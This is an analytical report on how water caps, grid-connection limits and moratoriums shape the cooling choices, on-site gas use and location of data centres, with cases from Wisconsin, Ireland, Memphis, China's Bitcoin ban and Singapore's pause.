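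Evaporative assistance needs about 1 million gallons on the hottest day for the same load. Its annual WUE is about an eighth of that of cooling towers, but it requires 40 per cent as much water capacity. The operator of an AI data centre in Wisconsin expects to need water for at most 480 hours a year and to use an average of 23,000 gallons a day, but it has asked for a capacity of 700,000 gallons a day, about 30 times the average.

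Han and colleagues project that American data centres will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity between 2024 and 2030. New York City's supply averages about 1,000 million gallons a day. They assume that water use per kWh stays at its 2024 level, and the range reflects different rates of growth in computing. If water use per kWh falls by 10 per cent a year, the need drops to between 227 and 604 million gallons a day.

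The projection assumes that daily peaks across the industry are 4.5 times the average, although peaks at individual sites are often six times the average. Using six throughout would raise the main range to about 930 to 1,940 million gallons. But the total adds up what each site would reserve, and the sites would not all peak on the same day. Operators also often reserve more than they expect to use. The projection is therefore a better guide to the pipes and treatment works needed than to how much water will be taken from rivers.

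The new infrastructure would be worth $7 billion to $58 billion, at $10 million to $40 million per million gallons of daily capacity. Although this is little compared with the AI industry's spending, it is a large sum for a town's water utility.

Limited water capacity can push operators towards dry cooling even without a legal cap. Loudoun Water in Northern Virginia serves data centres with a computing load of about 4,000 MW. They withdrew at most 10.9 million gallons on any day in 2024, and many of them use dry cooling. Han and colleagues estimate that peak demand would have been 20 to 50 million gallons a day if all of them had relied on evaporative cooling. The utility had less than 30 million gallons a day to spare in 2022. Han and colleagues attribute the choice of dry cooling partly to this limit and partly to servers that tolerate warmer conditions.

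### The claim of a 25 to 35 per cent electricity saving

Han and colleagues base their figure of a 25 to 35 per cent saving from evaporative cooling on company statements. They quote, for example, the statement that evaporative cooling at new data centres in Louisiana "reduces electricity demand by 25–35%" during the summer peak. The wording comes from an announcement by Amazon (2026), which the American Public Power Association quoted at length.

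The figure predates the Louisiana project. In October 2025, Amazon wrote that evaporative systems can cut "operational energy use" by 25 to 35 per cent in peak summer periods, adding in a footnote that results vary by location and climate. In a later account of its cooling, Amazon wrote instead that chillers typically need 25 to 35 per cent more electricity, which means that avoiding them would save only 20 to 26 per cent. None of these statements cites a study or makes clear whether the percentage applies to the whole site or only to its cooling.

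The original claim that evaporation saves 25 to 35 per cent of electricity is one company's estimate for its own designs in hot weather. If it applies to the whole site, a site with a PUE of 1.10 on a hot day would have a PUE of 1.47 to 1.69 without evaporation. Han and colleagues assume a much smaller difference in their own cost comparison, where evaporation lowers the peak PUE by 0.15. For a site that would otherwise have a PUE of 1.30, that is a saving of about 12 per cent. They also give a wider range of 10 to 35 per cent, which includes a 2022 statement from Google. Evaporation clearly saves electricity, but the 25 to 35 per cent estimate should not be applied to a full year.

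The cost comparison is between water infrastructure for evaporative cooling and new power plants as ways to meet peak demand. For a 100 MW computing load, the water infrastructure would cost an estimated $12.5 million to $62.5 million, while the generators that evaporation would make unnecessary would cost $37 million to $71 million. The generator estimate assumes a saving of 30 MW, twice the 15 MW that a PUE difference of 0.15 implies, because operators typically reserve about twice the power they use. Without the doubling, the generators would cost about $19 million to $35 million, and evaporation would be cheaper only where water infrastructure costs relatively little.

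### What WUE leaves out

Water usage effectiveness (WUE) covers only water consumed on site. Morrison and colleagues estimate that developing Olmo 3, a family of open language models, used 12.3 GWh of electricity and 15.9 million litres of water, including experiments and failed runs. Almost all of that water evaporated at power plants, while the reported WUE of the Texas cluster was zero.

Shehabi and colleagues' estimate that indirect water use is about twelve times direct use may be too high. ITIF points out that the estimate includes evaporation from hydropower reservoirs and leaves out both behind-the-meter generation and contracts for renewable electricity. The estimate works out at about 4.4 litres per kWh, compared with 1.8 for the average steam-driven plant. Using the lower figure would reduce the ratio to about five to one. The Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI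 data centers* describes research by Guidi and Dominici, who estimate that 472 large American data centres use about 300 billion litres a year, three-quarters of it for electricity, which gives a ratio of three to one.

These ratios include the water used to generate all of a data centre's electricity, most of which runs the servers, so they don't measure the effect of ending evaporative cooling at a site. Dry cooling increases only the electricity used for cooling, which is why, in the first case above, it adds 0.12 litres of indirect water for each litre saved rather than twelve. A high ratio is a reason to use cleaner electricity, or less of it, but it does not make a limit on direct water use pointless.

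An annual WUE is also a poor guide to the peak. One company reported a WUE of 0.14 across its Northern Virginia sites in 2023, while Han and colleagues calculate that it planned its Leesburg campus around a peak of about 1.15. They propose that operators report a peak WUE, the year's highest daily ratio of water to computing electricity.

The condition of the local river matters even more. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that withdrawing 14 million litres a day during a drought would take 0.05 per cent of the flow available for use on the Missouri River, but 104 per cent on Arizona's Salt River. Of two data centres with the same WUE, one could therefore have a negligible effect on its river while the other needs more water than its river can supply.

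Drinking water and reclaimed wastewater also count equally in WUE. Amazon runs 26 data centres entirely on reclaimed water and has contracts for 130 more. Such a site saves electricity through evaporative cooling without using a town's drinking water, but its WUE is the same as if it used drinking water.

Comparisons with an industry average also depend on which average is used. In October 2025, Amazon compared its WUE of 0.15 with an industry average of 0.36. On a later page, it compares a WUE of 0.12 with an average of 0.84 and describes its data centres as more than seven times as efficient as the industry. Against the earlier average, they would be three times as efficient, so most of the apparent improvement comes from the change of benchmark.

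### Sites that changed their cooling

The clearest documented switch is in Uruguay, where Google planned a large data centre that would have used up to 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day. The project met public opposition during the country's worst drought in seven decades, and Akinade and colleagues report that Google redesigned it to use air cooling. Drought and protest, rather than a numerical cap, drove this input substitution. Determining its full effect would require comparing the electricity use of the two designs.

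In Chile, an environmental court partly overturned Google's permit for a data centre in 2024. The ruling is weaker evidence on cooling, because a company that loses a permit can delay the project, shrink it or build elsewhere instead of changing the cooling design. Project Blue in Tucson is closer to the Uruguayan case, because it lost access to city water and then dropped its water-cooled design.

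Companies sometimes avoid evaporative cooling voluntarily. Amazon says it chose not to use it in Cape Town, South Africa, or Querétaro, Mexico, because both regions are short of water. A cap on evaporation would not have constrained those sites.

Akinade and colleagues argue that these substitutions can reinforce themselves. Water stress leads operators to choose cooling that uses more electricity, which raises indirect water use and leaves less power for computing. The worked example suggests that the water part of this loop is usually weak, since most of the water saved on site is still saved after indirect use is counted. The loss of power for computing is more serious at a site whose grid connection is already fully used.

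### Does warm-water cooling remove the trade-off?

Water carries heat far better than air, so liquid-cooled chips can stay within their temperature limits even when the coolant is quite warm. Warm coolant can release its heat to the outside air without a chiller, which engineers call free cooling. If the coolant can be warm enough, a dry cooler is enough in almost any weather, and an operator can avoid consuming water for cooling with little extra electricity.

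Zhang and colleagues calculated how warm the coolant entering the racks must be to allow free cooling for at least 99.5 per cent of the year. With an evaporative tower, 33 °C is warm enough in every climate zone, while a dry cooler needs 49 °C. Of the 57 cities, only Abu Dhabi needed warmer coolant, by one degree with either system. Nvidia has designed its Rubin generation of AI hardware for coolant at up to 45 °C. At that temperature, dry coolers alone would be enough on about 77 per cent of the world's land.

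The results strongly support the view that the trade-off is shrinking. Dry cooling had a lower PUE than evaporative cooling in 75.6 per cent of the combinations of climate and coolant temperature, and its median PUE was 1.075 against 1.083. When the air is cool enough for the dry cooler's fans to turn slowly, they use less electricity than the tower's spray pumps. A water cap in those conditions would save about 1.2 litres of water per kWh and slightly reduce electricity use, so it would not shift the burden from water to electricity.

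Liquid cooling also helps operators who are replacing older systems. At a typical coolant temperature of 30 °C, dry-cooled liquid systems used 25 to 50 per cent less cooling energy than a conventional air-cooled data centre with water-cooled chillers, so an operator who switches can save both water and electricity. Combining liquid cooling with evaporation would save more, at 33 to 56 per cent of the cooling energy. A water cap that rules out evaporation would therefore still lead to higher electricity use at 30 °C than the evaporative system.

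The figure of 75.6 per cent is not a forecast of how often dry cooling will outperform towers, because it gives equal weight to every coolant temperature from 20 to 50 °C, including many warmer than those in current use. It also assumes that the towers' spray pumps run all the time, though an operator could switch them off in cool weather and reduce the towers' disadvantage.

Warm coolant makes chips run hotter, and hotter chips leak more current, so the servers draw more power to do the same work. Zhang and colleagues find that, with evaporative cooling and current chips, total electricity use is lowest with coolant at 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco. Both are far below the 49 °C that would let dry coolers work everywhere. Better chip cooling may remove this extra power use, but it is unclear whether Rubin's power use stays constant at 45 °C.

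Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total power divided by its server power, so it can improve even when warmer coolant makes the servers draw more power. Suppose warmer coolant cuts a site's cooling power from 6 MW to 4 MW but raises its server power from 100 MW to 103 MW. PUE improves from 1.06 to 1.04, while total power rises from 106 MW to 107 MW. A government that relaxed its power limits for sites with a good PUE could therefore reward a site for using more electricity.

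The simulations also report annual averages for servers cooled entirely by liquid. Real AI racks release about 20 per cent or more of their heat into the air, according to Han and colleagues, and air-cooled equipment needs lower temperatures. On the hottest days evaporation can save a useful amount of power, which helps to explain why the closed-loop site in Indiana has secured 8 million gallons a day. At the Wisconsin site, dry coolers serve the liquid-cooled AI servers and evaporative assistance serves the rest. The site will use little water over the year, but the town still has to be able to deliver 700,000 gallons on a hot day.

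## Limits on grid connections and the turn to on-site gas

An operator that gives up evaporative cooling needs more electricity, which the local grid cannot always supply. Ireland's energy regulator nearly stopped new data-centre connections around Dublin in 2021, and in much of the United States developers wait years for a connection. Many now plan to burn natural gas at the site instead, which can raise carbon emissions and local air pollution. Without the limit, however, grid power plants would have burned some gas to supply the same electricity, so the limit does not cause all of the on-site plants' emissions.

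### Ireland's halt to new connections

Data centres used 21 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2023, according to *Data centres in the context of Ireland's carbon budgets* (Daly, 2024), which Friends of the Earth Ireland commissioned. Their demand had grown by 22.6 per cent a year since 2015, compared with 0.4 per cent in the rest of the economy.

In November 2021 the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU) told the grid operators to apply strict criteria to new data centres. A minister later told the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, that the operators had to consider whether the site was in a constrained part of the grid, whether the developer could reduce consumption on request, and whether the developer could bring on-site generation or storage at least equal to its demand. The CRU said that a moratorium would not be appropriate, but the law firm William Fry's briefing *CRU publishes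 long awaited final policy on data centre connections* describes the result as a de facto moratorium. In 2022 Data Center Dynamics reported that new applicants in Dublin could expect no connection before 2028.

The halt did not affect developers who already had connection agreements, which covered more than 1 GW of projects still to be built. Data centres' electricity use rose by 20 per cent in 2023 as contracted sites filled up. The halt did affect developers seeking new connections. Microsoft, AWS and Equinix reportedly paused projects, and the developer Dataplex went into liquidation after the grid operator EirGrid refused power at two of its sites.

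Developers could get round the halt with a gas connection, and the 2021 criteria encouraged this. In Daly's view, only gas or oil generators could realistically meet the on-site generation requirement at scale. Developers could also build "islanded" sites, which have no grid connection and run mainly on fossil fuel.

The government tried to stop data centres from turning to on-site gas in July 2022 by stating that islanded data centres, which have no connection to the electricity grid, would conflict with national policy. The climate minister, Eamon Ryan, also wrote to Gas Networks Ireland, which runs the gas network, saying it should sign no more contracts with data centres powered mainly by on-site fossil fuel. The company replied that the Gas Act obliged it to connect customers, but it paused new connections while it consulted the regulator.

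The table separately lists enquiries, contracts and sites that burn gas. The 2023 figures come from a ministerial answer to the Oireachtas and the 2024 figures from Daly.

| Stage | November 2023 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal enquiry, no contract | 19 sites, 8,100 MW | 22 sites, 9,300 MW |
| Contract signed | 11 sites, 2,100 MW | 11 sites, 2,100 MW |
| Connected to the gas network | Not given | 7 sites, 1,800 MW |
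| Burning gas | Not given | 5 sites at most |

Enquiries grew during the year but the number of contracts did not change, so the pause seems to have blocked the switch to on-site gas. Enquiries are a poor guide to what developers would have built without the pause. Individual requests ranged from 3 MW to 1,300 MW and reflected long-term ambitions that still needed planning permission and money.

The contracted capacities also make on-site generation look larger than it is. Daly treats them as the fuel a site could burn at its peak, not the electricity it could generate. At an assumed efficiency of 38 per cent, 2,100 MW of gas would yield about 800 MW of power. If all 11 sites burned gas at that rate all year, they would use 18,400 GWh, or 38 per cent of Ireland's gas consumption, which Daly calls an implausible upper bound. Gas Networks Ireland forecast that the same sites would use 200 GWh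 in 2023/24 and 2,700 GWh in 2030/31. Burning 200 GWh of gas would generate about 76 GWh of electricity, roughly 1 per cent of what data centres took from the grid in 2023. Most of the contracted sites probably have a grid connection too, and some may use gas only as a backup, but nobody publishes how much gas they burn.

Even at the forecast level, this gas use affects whether Ireland can meet its legal limits on emissions. Emissions from on-site generators count towards the ceiling for commercial and public services, not the one for electricity. Daly calculates that the 11 contracted sites would push that sector at least 2.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over its ceiling of 12 million for 2021 to 2030. Official projections had left these emissions out. The halt thus eased pressure on the electricity sector partly by moving emissions to a sector that had been on course to meet its limit.

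### The 2025 rule and the dispute over gas

On 12 December 2025 the CRU replaced the 2021 criteria with a policy for all new data-centre applications (Arthur Cox, *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland*, 2025). The new policy reopened the grid to sites that can cover their own demand. The thresholds below, from A&L Goodbody's *Data centres and the grid* (2026), apply to the most power a site may draw from the grid, in megavolt-amperes (MVA). For a data centre, 1 MVA is roughly 1 MW.

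| Grid allowance | Generation or storage | Renewable electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 MVA | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 to 10 MVA | Own generating unit that can cover the full allowance | 80% of annual demand |
| 10 MVA or more | Generation or storage, on site or nearby, that can cover the full allowance | 80% of annual demand |

The generators and batteries must take part in the wholesale electricity market. A data centre has six years from the date it receives power to meet the renewable condition, and the renewable electricity must come from Ireland. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) states that, for the largest group, this electricity must come from new projects. The grid operators can still refuse any site in a constrained area, including one below 1 MVA, so the policy does not guarantee that Dublin will reopen to new connections.

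Whether this policy entrenches gas depends on how often the generators run. The CRU requires the ability to generate, and a site that runs a gas plant for only a few days a year would burn little fuel. The plant could also help the grid on a winter evening when supply is short. A developer who installs batteries instead would burn no gas on site, though batteries can usually supply power for hours, not for a week of low wind.

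In The Irish Times' *Data centre expansion policy prolongs reliance on fossil fuels*, Daly expects heavier use of gas, arguing that only gas can grow fast enough to meet the demand and that the six-year delay weakens the renewable condition. The CRU anticipates up to 5.8 GW of new data-centre capacity beyond what developers have already contracted. It did not assess the effect on emissions because it believes it has no legal power to regulate them, a view environmental groups dispute. Daly cites an approved project in Ennis, County Clare, that would get two-thirds of its power from on-site gas. Its emissions are projected to reach 10 to 20 per cent of the electricity sector's ceiling for 2030.

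The renewable condition also applies to annual totals. Suppose a site draws a constant 100 MW, or 876 GWh a year, and contracts for 701 GWh of wind power to meet the 80 per cent target. If only 500 GWh arrives when the site can use it, the site could burn gas for the other 376 GWh and still meet the target. The surplus 201 GWh of wind would go to other customers, and it would offset some of the gas emissions only if it replaced fossil power. Daly would require data centres to match renewable supply to demand in real time and to add no new fossil fuel use.

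There is no evidence yet on which side is right. An environmental organisation has challenged the policy in court, partly because it allows on-site fossil fuel to meet up to 20 per cent of demand. By April 2026 the case was still at the preliminary stage, and the grid operators had not yet published the application process due in March.

### Waiting for a connection in the United States

A wait of several years for a grid connection has much the same effect as a cap on a developer who wants to open a data centre next year, although no American law caps data centres' grid power nationwide. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas, who runs Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, finds that developers of more than a quarter of planned American data-centre capacity intend to build their own power supply. About 92 per cent of these projects date from 2025 or later.

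Developers would prefer combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine, but the equipment has a backlog of several years. Most projects therefore use simple-cycle turbines, which waste that heat, or large engines. Some have bought truck-mounted generators, turbines derived from aircraft engines, and second-hand industrial machines. One developer placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generator.

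Getting power sooner is worth far more to them than saving fuel. Thomas puts the revenue of an AI data centre at $10 million to $12 million per megawatt a year. A simple-cycle turbine burns 10,688 British thermal units (Btu) of gas per kWh and a combined-cycle plant 7,614, according to *The Power Behind AI* (Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Environmental Integrity Project (EIP). If gas costs $4 per million Btu, the simple-cycle turbine's extra fuel costs about $108,000 per megawatt a year. A year's delay would forfeit roughly a hundred times as much revenue. A carbon price would have to be very high to make that delay worthwhile.

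Simple-cycle turbines need no water for steam, so a developer who leaves the grid for on-site gas may reduce indirect water use while increasing carbon emissions.

### Three counts of planned gas plants

In March 2026 the energy research firm BloombergNEF counted 2 GW of on-site gas generation running at data centres worldwide and 114 GW planned, with almost 90 per cent of the projects in the United States (*Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). By August its list of American projects alone had reached 126 GW. Day and Chediak (2026) used that list to estimate emissions in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*.

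| Source | What it counts | Planned capacity | Annual emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, March 2026 | 115 projects worldwide | 114 GW | No estimate |
| BloombergNEF, August 2026 | 99 American plants | 126 GW | 318 million tonnes |
| Cleanview, mid-2026 | 59 American data centres | About 90 GW, including 2 GW running | No estimate |
| EIP, April 2026 | 74 American plants of 100 MW or more, none yet built | 143 GW | 600 million tonnes |

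EIP, an environmental watchdog, puts its total at 662 million US tons (600 million tonnes). That figure covers all greenhouse gases, while Day and Chediak count only carbon dioxide.

The organisations count different things. Cleanview counts data centres, and one campus may have several power plants. EIP counts any power plant that would supply some electricity directly to a data centre, even if it might later sell power to the grid. Two very large proposals, Fermi America's plan in the Texas Panhandle and the Portsmouth project in Ohio, account for 20 GW of EIP's total. Fermi had not announced a main customer for its data centre when EIP wrote its report.

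Estimates of what is under construction vary even more, from 7.5 GW worldwide in BloombergNEF's March count to about 1 GW in Cleanview's. BloombergNEF relied on permits, news reports and company announcements, while Thomas checked satellite images for work on the generators. That could explain much of the gap.

The two emissions estimates agree more closely than they appear to. EIP's total is 1.89 times Day and Chediak's. EIP counts 13 per cent more capacity and assumes that plants without permit records run all 8,760 hours of the year, while Day and Chediak assume 60 per cent use. Multiplied together, these two differences account for the whole gap. Both estimates imply emissions of about 480 kilograms per megawatt-hour. At 60 per cent use, EIP's plants would emit about 360 million tonnes.

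For plants with permit records, EIP uses the "potential to emit", which assumes that equipment runs at the maximum the permit allows. Actual emissions are likely to be lower, because servers do not draw full power all the time and a site without a grid connection needs spare turbines in case some fail. However, EIP's figures mostly exclude the data centres' diesel generators and leave out leaks from new pipelines, and some plants exceed their permits.

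The bigger uncertainty is how many plants developers will build. If the 126 GW of plants on BloombergNEF's list ran at 60 per cent of capacity, they would generate 662 TWh a year. Smith and colleagues expect all American data centres to use 649 TWh in 2030, most of which will come from the grid if current patterns hold. Either their forecast is far too low or developers will not build most of these plants this decade. Some companies propose several sites and build only one.

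Projects that had not applied for an air permit accounted for 58 per cent of EIP's emissions total. Those with final permits could emit up to 121 million tonnes a year. If they emitted 60 per cent of that maximum, they would add 73 million tonnes, about 5 per cent of the American power sector's 1,485 million tonnes in 2025. Thomas expects between 5 and 13 GW to be running by the end of 2027, depending on permits and construction. If those plants ran at 60 per cent of capacity and emitted 480 kilograms per megawatt-hour, they would produce 13 to 33 million tonnes a year, or 1 to 2 per cent of the sector's emissions. Day and Chediak's increase of 20 per cent is a reasonable estimate for the whole list but too high for the next few years.

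### xAI's turbines around Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, accounted for three-quarters of the on-site generation that Thomas found running in mid-2026. It had 1,498 MW of gas turbines serving its two Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee.

Bird and colleagues describe how the first site, Colossus 1, outgrew its grid supply. The Greater Memphis Chamber of Commerce announced the site in June 2024, and xAI said it launched it in 122 days. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, approved 150 MW of grid power and later another 150 MW. xAI wanted more power than local suppliers could provide, so it brought in gas turbines. An aerial survey by the Southern Environmental Law Center and a partner organisation counted 35 turbines, and thermal images showed at least 33 running. The centre then gave notice that it would sue on behalf of the NAACP, a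 civil rights organisation. xAI removed all but 15 turbines, and the county health department issued a permit for those 15.

For Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where a different authority issues air permits. In July 2025 the Mississippi regulator told the company it needed no permit, because the turbines sat on trailers and would stay for less than a year. According to the NAACP's complaint, the company installed turbines there between August and December 2025 (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). By April 2026 there were at least 27, with a capacity of at least 495 MW.

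The NAACP sued that month under the Clean Air Act, and in May it asked for an emergency order to stop the pollution. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, says in *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* that xAI had meanwhile added more turbines without permits. On 19 October a federal court refused the Justice Department's request to end the case, and on 30 October Judge Debra Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss it. She ruled that the turbines do not qualify for the exemption for "mobile sources" and that the state's earlier advice does not bind the court. The lawsuit continues, and the court has not yet decided on penalties.

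On 10 March 2026, the state board approved a separate permit for a permanent plant at the same site, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI's Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines* (2026). The NAACP appealed, partly because the board had not required xAI to buy offsets, which means paying for pollution cuts at other sources nearby, even though the Memphis area fails the federal smog standard. Illan Ireland's *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* (2026) reports that the board upheld the permit after a hearing on 9 and 10 November. Offsets would have acted like the second cap in Holland's analysis, because every extra tonne of smog-forming gas from the turbines would have required a cut somewhere nearby.

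The temporary turbines appear to be much dirtier than the permanent ones. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or 3.4 tons per megawatt. For the permanent 1,240 MW plant, Bird and colleagues list 1,381 tons of nitrogen oxides, soot and other regulated pollutants combined, or 1.1 tons per megawatt. Both figures are maximums, and the NAACP is a party to the lawsuit. The comparison still suggests that residents bear much of the burden of getting power quickly. A developer who waits for a permit usually has to install better pollution controls.

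Memphis is the clearest American case of input substitution, because xAI used its grid allowance and then added gas generation when it needed more power. But the grid limit came from a shortage of supply, not a rule designed to reduce data centres' footprint. It is also unclear whether stricter rules in Memphis led the company to Mississippi or whether it found a suitable site there.

### What the grid would have burned instead

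Finding the effect of a connection limit requires comparing an on-site plant's emissions with what would have been emitted without the limit. The permit figures for the permanent Southaven plant give 535 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per megawatt-hour. The table subtracts several alternatives from this figure: Bird and colleagues' factor for a combined-cycle plant, Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid's factor for coal, and a national average of about 360 kilograms.

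| What would have happened otherwise | Emissions avoided (kg per MWh) | Net change (kg per MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Coal plants on the grid supply the power | 950 | −415 |
| Combined-cycle gas plants supply it | 390 | +145 |
| The average American mix supplies it | 360 | +175 |
| New wind or solar farms supply it | About 0 | +535 |
| The computing does not happen | 0 | +535 |

If the grid would have supplied the data centre from efficient gas plants, 73 per cent of the on-site emissions would have occurred anyway. If a coal plant would have run more instead, on-site gas reduces emissions. The grid's average mix is a weak guide to which plants would have met the extra demand, because nuclear plants and wind farms generally already run as much as they can, so they do not produce more when a data centre opens.

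The choice of method also matters in Ireland. Daly estimates that new data centres' use of grid electricity will cause nearly 6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 2021 and 2030 if they are assigned the grid's average mix. If contracts with renewable projects cover 16 per cent of their demand and gas plants supply the rest, the estimate rises to 14.6 million tonnes. The second method better reflects the effect of new demand, because data centres' demand grew by more than Irish wind generation between 2017 and 2023. Under that method, on-site gas in Ireland mainly replaces gas burned at larger and more efficient plants. Sites that burn more than 20 MW of fuel also need EU ETS permits, so cuts elsewhere in Europe would offset part of any increase.

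A developer waiting in a queue, though, could not use the grid at first, so the alternative was to wait or build elsewhere. Suppose the Southaven plant runs steadily for ten years, a grid connection would have arrived after three, and combined-cycle plants would then have supplied the power. If the computing would otherwise have waited for the connection, all of the plant's emissions in the first three years are additional, as are 145 kilograms per megawatt-hour after that. Together these make up about 49 per cent of the plant's ten-year total. If xAI switched to the grid as soon as it could, the additional emissions would fall to 30 per cent of that total and end after the third year. If another company would have done the same computing elsewhere during the wait, the additional share would be lower still.

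Day and Chediak's 20 per cent figure compares the new plants' emissions with the sector's emissions today, so it includes the effect of data centres' growth as well as that of leaving the grid. If combined-cycle plants on the grid would otherwise have generated the same electricity, leaving the grid would add about 92 million tonnes, or 6 per cent of the sector's emissions, because the simple-cycle turbines burn 40 per cent more gas.

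Bird and colleagues warn that on-site plants also compete with utilities for turbines and gas. If a data centre buys a large turbine that a utility wanted, grid plants may burn less gas, or an old coal plant may stay open. Competition for equipment matters less with truck-mounted generators and ship engines, which utilities rarely buy.

### Queues, demand or policy

Ireland offers the best evidence that policy can push data centres towards gas, because its 2021 criteria favoured applicants with their own generation. But even these criteria explain only why sites wanted generators, not how much they would run them.

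In the United States, developers and analysts mostly attribute the turn to on-site gas to the wait for a grid connection. David Pomerantz of the Energy and Policy Institute, which monitors utilities, told Day and Chediak that the whole sector is under "immense, immense pressure" to get power fast. Federal policy is unlikely to have started the trend, because BloombergNEF had already counted most of the planned capacity by March 2026, when President Trump asked data-centre developers to build or pay for their own power supply. His request was a voluntary pledge meant to protect other customers from higher bills.

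The location of the plants suggests that the queue is only part of the explanation. Virginia has the most data centres of any state, at 398, but it is not among the five states where Bird and colleagues found the most planned gas plants. Those are Texas, Ohio, Pennsylvania, West Virginia and Wyoming, which together produce more than 60 per cent of the gas supplied to American consumers and all give data centres tax breaks. Ohio's tax break can also cover the power plant, and Texas offers grants and loans to gas plants that reserve no more than half their capacity for a data centre. The developer of a proposed plant in Tucker County, West Virginia, cited nearby gas fields, water and the lack of local zoning as reasons for choosing the site.

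Argus Media's *Texas leads US push to power data centers with gas* (2026) describes more demand than the Texas grid can handle. The state also has abundant gas, pipelines and land, so comparing it with other states cannot separate the effect of the queue from that of cheap fuel. A better test would follow similar projects in one state, some of which got a connection quickly while others had to wait. No such study of data centres appears to exist. If developers switch off their generators once they get a connection, the queue was probably the main reason they installed them. If they keep running them, price or control over their own supply must matter too.

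All of these explanations depend on rapid growth in demand, which created the queue. Faster connections would reduce the need for on-site gas, but they would also let developers open more data centres sooner, so total electricity use could rise.

On-site gas plants can also run into limits. Thomas reports that New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for a 2.45 GW plant at a data centre planned by OpenAI and Oracle, and that the data centre will probably miss its 2027 opening as a result. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW plant. Seven of the nine stages of computing capacity it promised Microsoft depend on that plant.

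## Moratoriums and bans: whether computing moved

A developer who cannot get a grid connection may still be able to build with gas turbines, but a moratorium or ban stops the data centre itself, so the developer has to wait, build elsewhere or drop the project. Governments have tried such restrictions on data centres and on Bitcoin miners, whose machines are easier to move than data centres.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

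Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to add transactions to a shared ledger and earn new coins when they win. In May 2021 China's central government called for a crackdown on mining, and over the next few weeks one province after another ordered miners to shut down. The network's total computing power had roughly halved by early July but returned to its earlier level by December.

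Bitcoin's design encouraged that recovery. At the time, the network paid out about 900 new coins a day, however many machines were running. When half the machines stopped, each remaining machine earned about twice as many coins, so a miner with idle equipment in China had a strong reason to ship it to any country with cheap power.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, estimates where mining takes place. Miners join pools that share the rewards, and several large pools tell the centre which internet addresses their members connect from. The table gives each country's share of the network's computing power.

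| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

Most of the change in national shares of computing power between April and August came from Chinese machines dropping out of the total. If every Chinese machine had stopped and none had moved, the American share would still have risen from 17 to about 31 per cent, and Kazakhstan's from 8 to 15 per cent. The recovery in total computing power later that year is better evidence of relocation, although some of it probably came from newly bought machines.

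Internet addresses are also easy to disguise. The Cambridge centre thinks some miners in China kept mining in secret using foreign addresses, which would explain how the country's share went from zero in August to more than a fifth in September. If so, the ban displaced less mining than the August figures suggest.

In *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint*, in the journal *Joule*, de Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues (2022) combined the centre's location data with the emissions of each region's electricity. They estimated that the renewable share of miners' power fell from about 42 per cent in 2020 to 25 per cent in August 2021, and that the power's carbon intensity rose by 17 per cent, from 478 to 558 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh. Many Chinese miners had spent the rainy season near hydropower dams in Sichuan and Yunnan, while mining in Kazakhstan and the United States relied more on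 coal and gas.

If the network's electricity use later returned to its earlier level and its carbon intensity stayed at the August level, the carbon leakage rate was above 100 per cent. This is uncertain because the August data counted the secret miners' electricity use under other countries.

AI data centres would be slower to move than mining operations. A miner can run machines in a warehouse or shipping container, with a modest internet connection and no customers waiting for a reply. AI servers need elaborate cooling, fibre and very reliable power. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) write in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that it can take four years or more to go from buying land to delivering a data centre. AI data centres also require much more investment, and data-protection laws can require some customers' records to stay in the country.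 AI has no equivalent of mining's fixed daily reward, which automatically passes to whoever is still running.

These differences matter most for data centres that already exist. China shut down working machines, but a moratorium mostly stops sites that haven't been built yet. Their developers can move to another location almost as easily as a miner can truck machines there.

### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

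Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019. Existing ones used about 7 per cent of the country's electricity, and land was scarce. The government ended the pause in 2022 but allowed very little new capacity. In 2023 it awarded about 80 MW to four applicants, and a 2024 plan offered at least 300 MW more.

Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, had about 10 MW of data-centre capacity in 2021. By 2024 the total was about 1.3 GW, including sites under construction or planned. Johor is close enough to serve Singapore's customers with almost no extra delay, and land and power cost less there.

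Some of that growth was clearly displaced demand. GDS, a Chinese data-centre company, bought land in Johor during the pause and later won a share of Singapore's 80 MW, so it wanted sites in both places. But much of the growth came after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when demand for AI computing rose around the world. Chinese technology companies were also looking for sites outside China, and Johor would have attracted many of them even without the pause.

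How much of Johor's 1.3 GW the pause caused depends on how fast Singapore would have grown without it. Singapore had about 1.4 GW in 2024. Growth of another 10 per cent a year for three years would have added about 460 MW, roughly a third of Johor's total. Another 25 per cent a year would have added about 1.3 GW, which could account for all of Johor's capacity. Neither rate is implausible, so this comparison cannot show how much the pause caused. The low allowances after 2022 probably also contributed.

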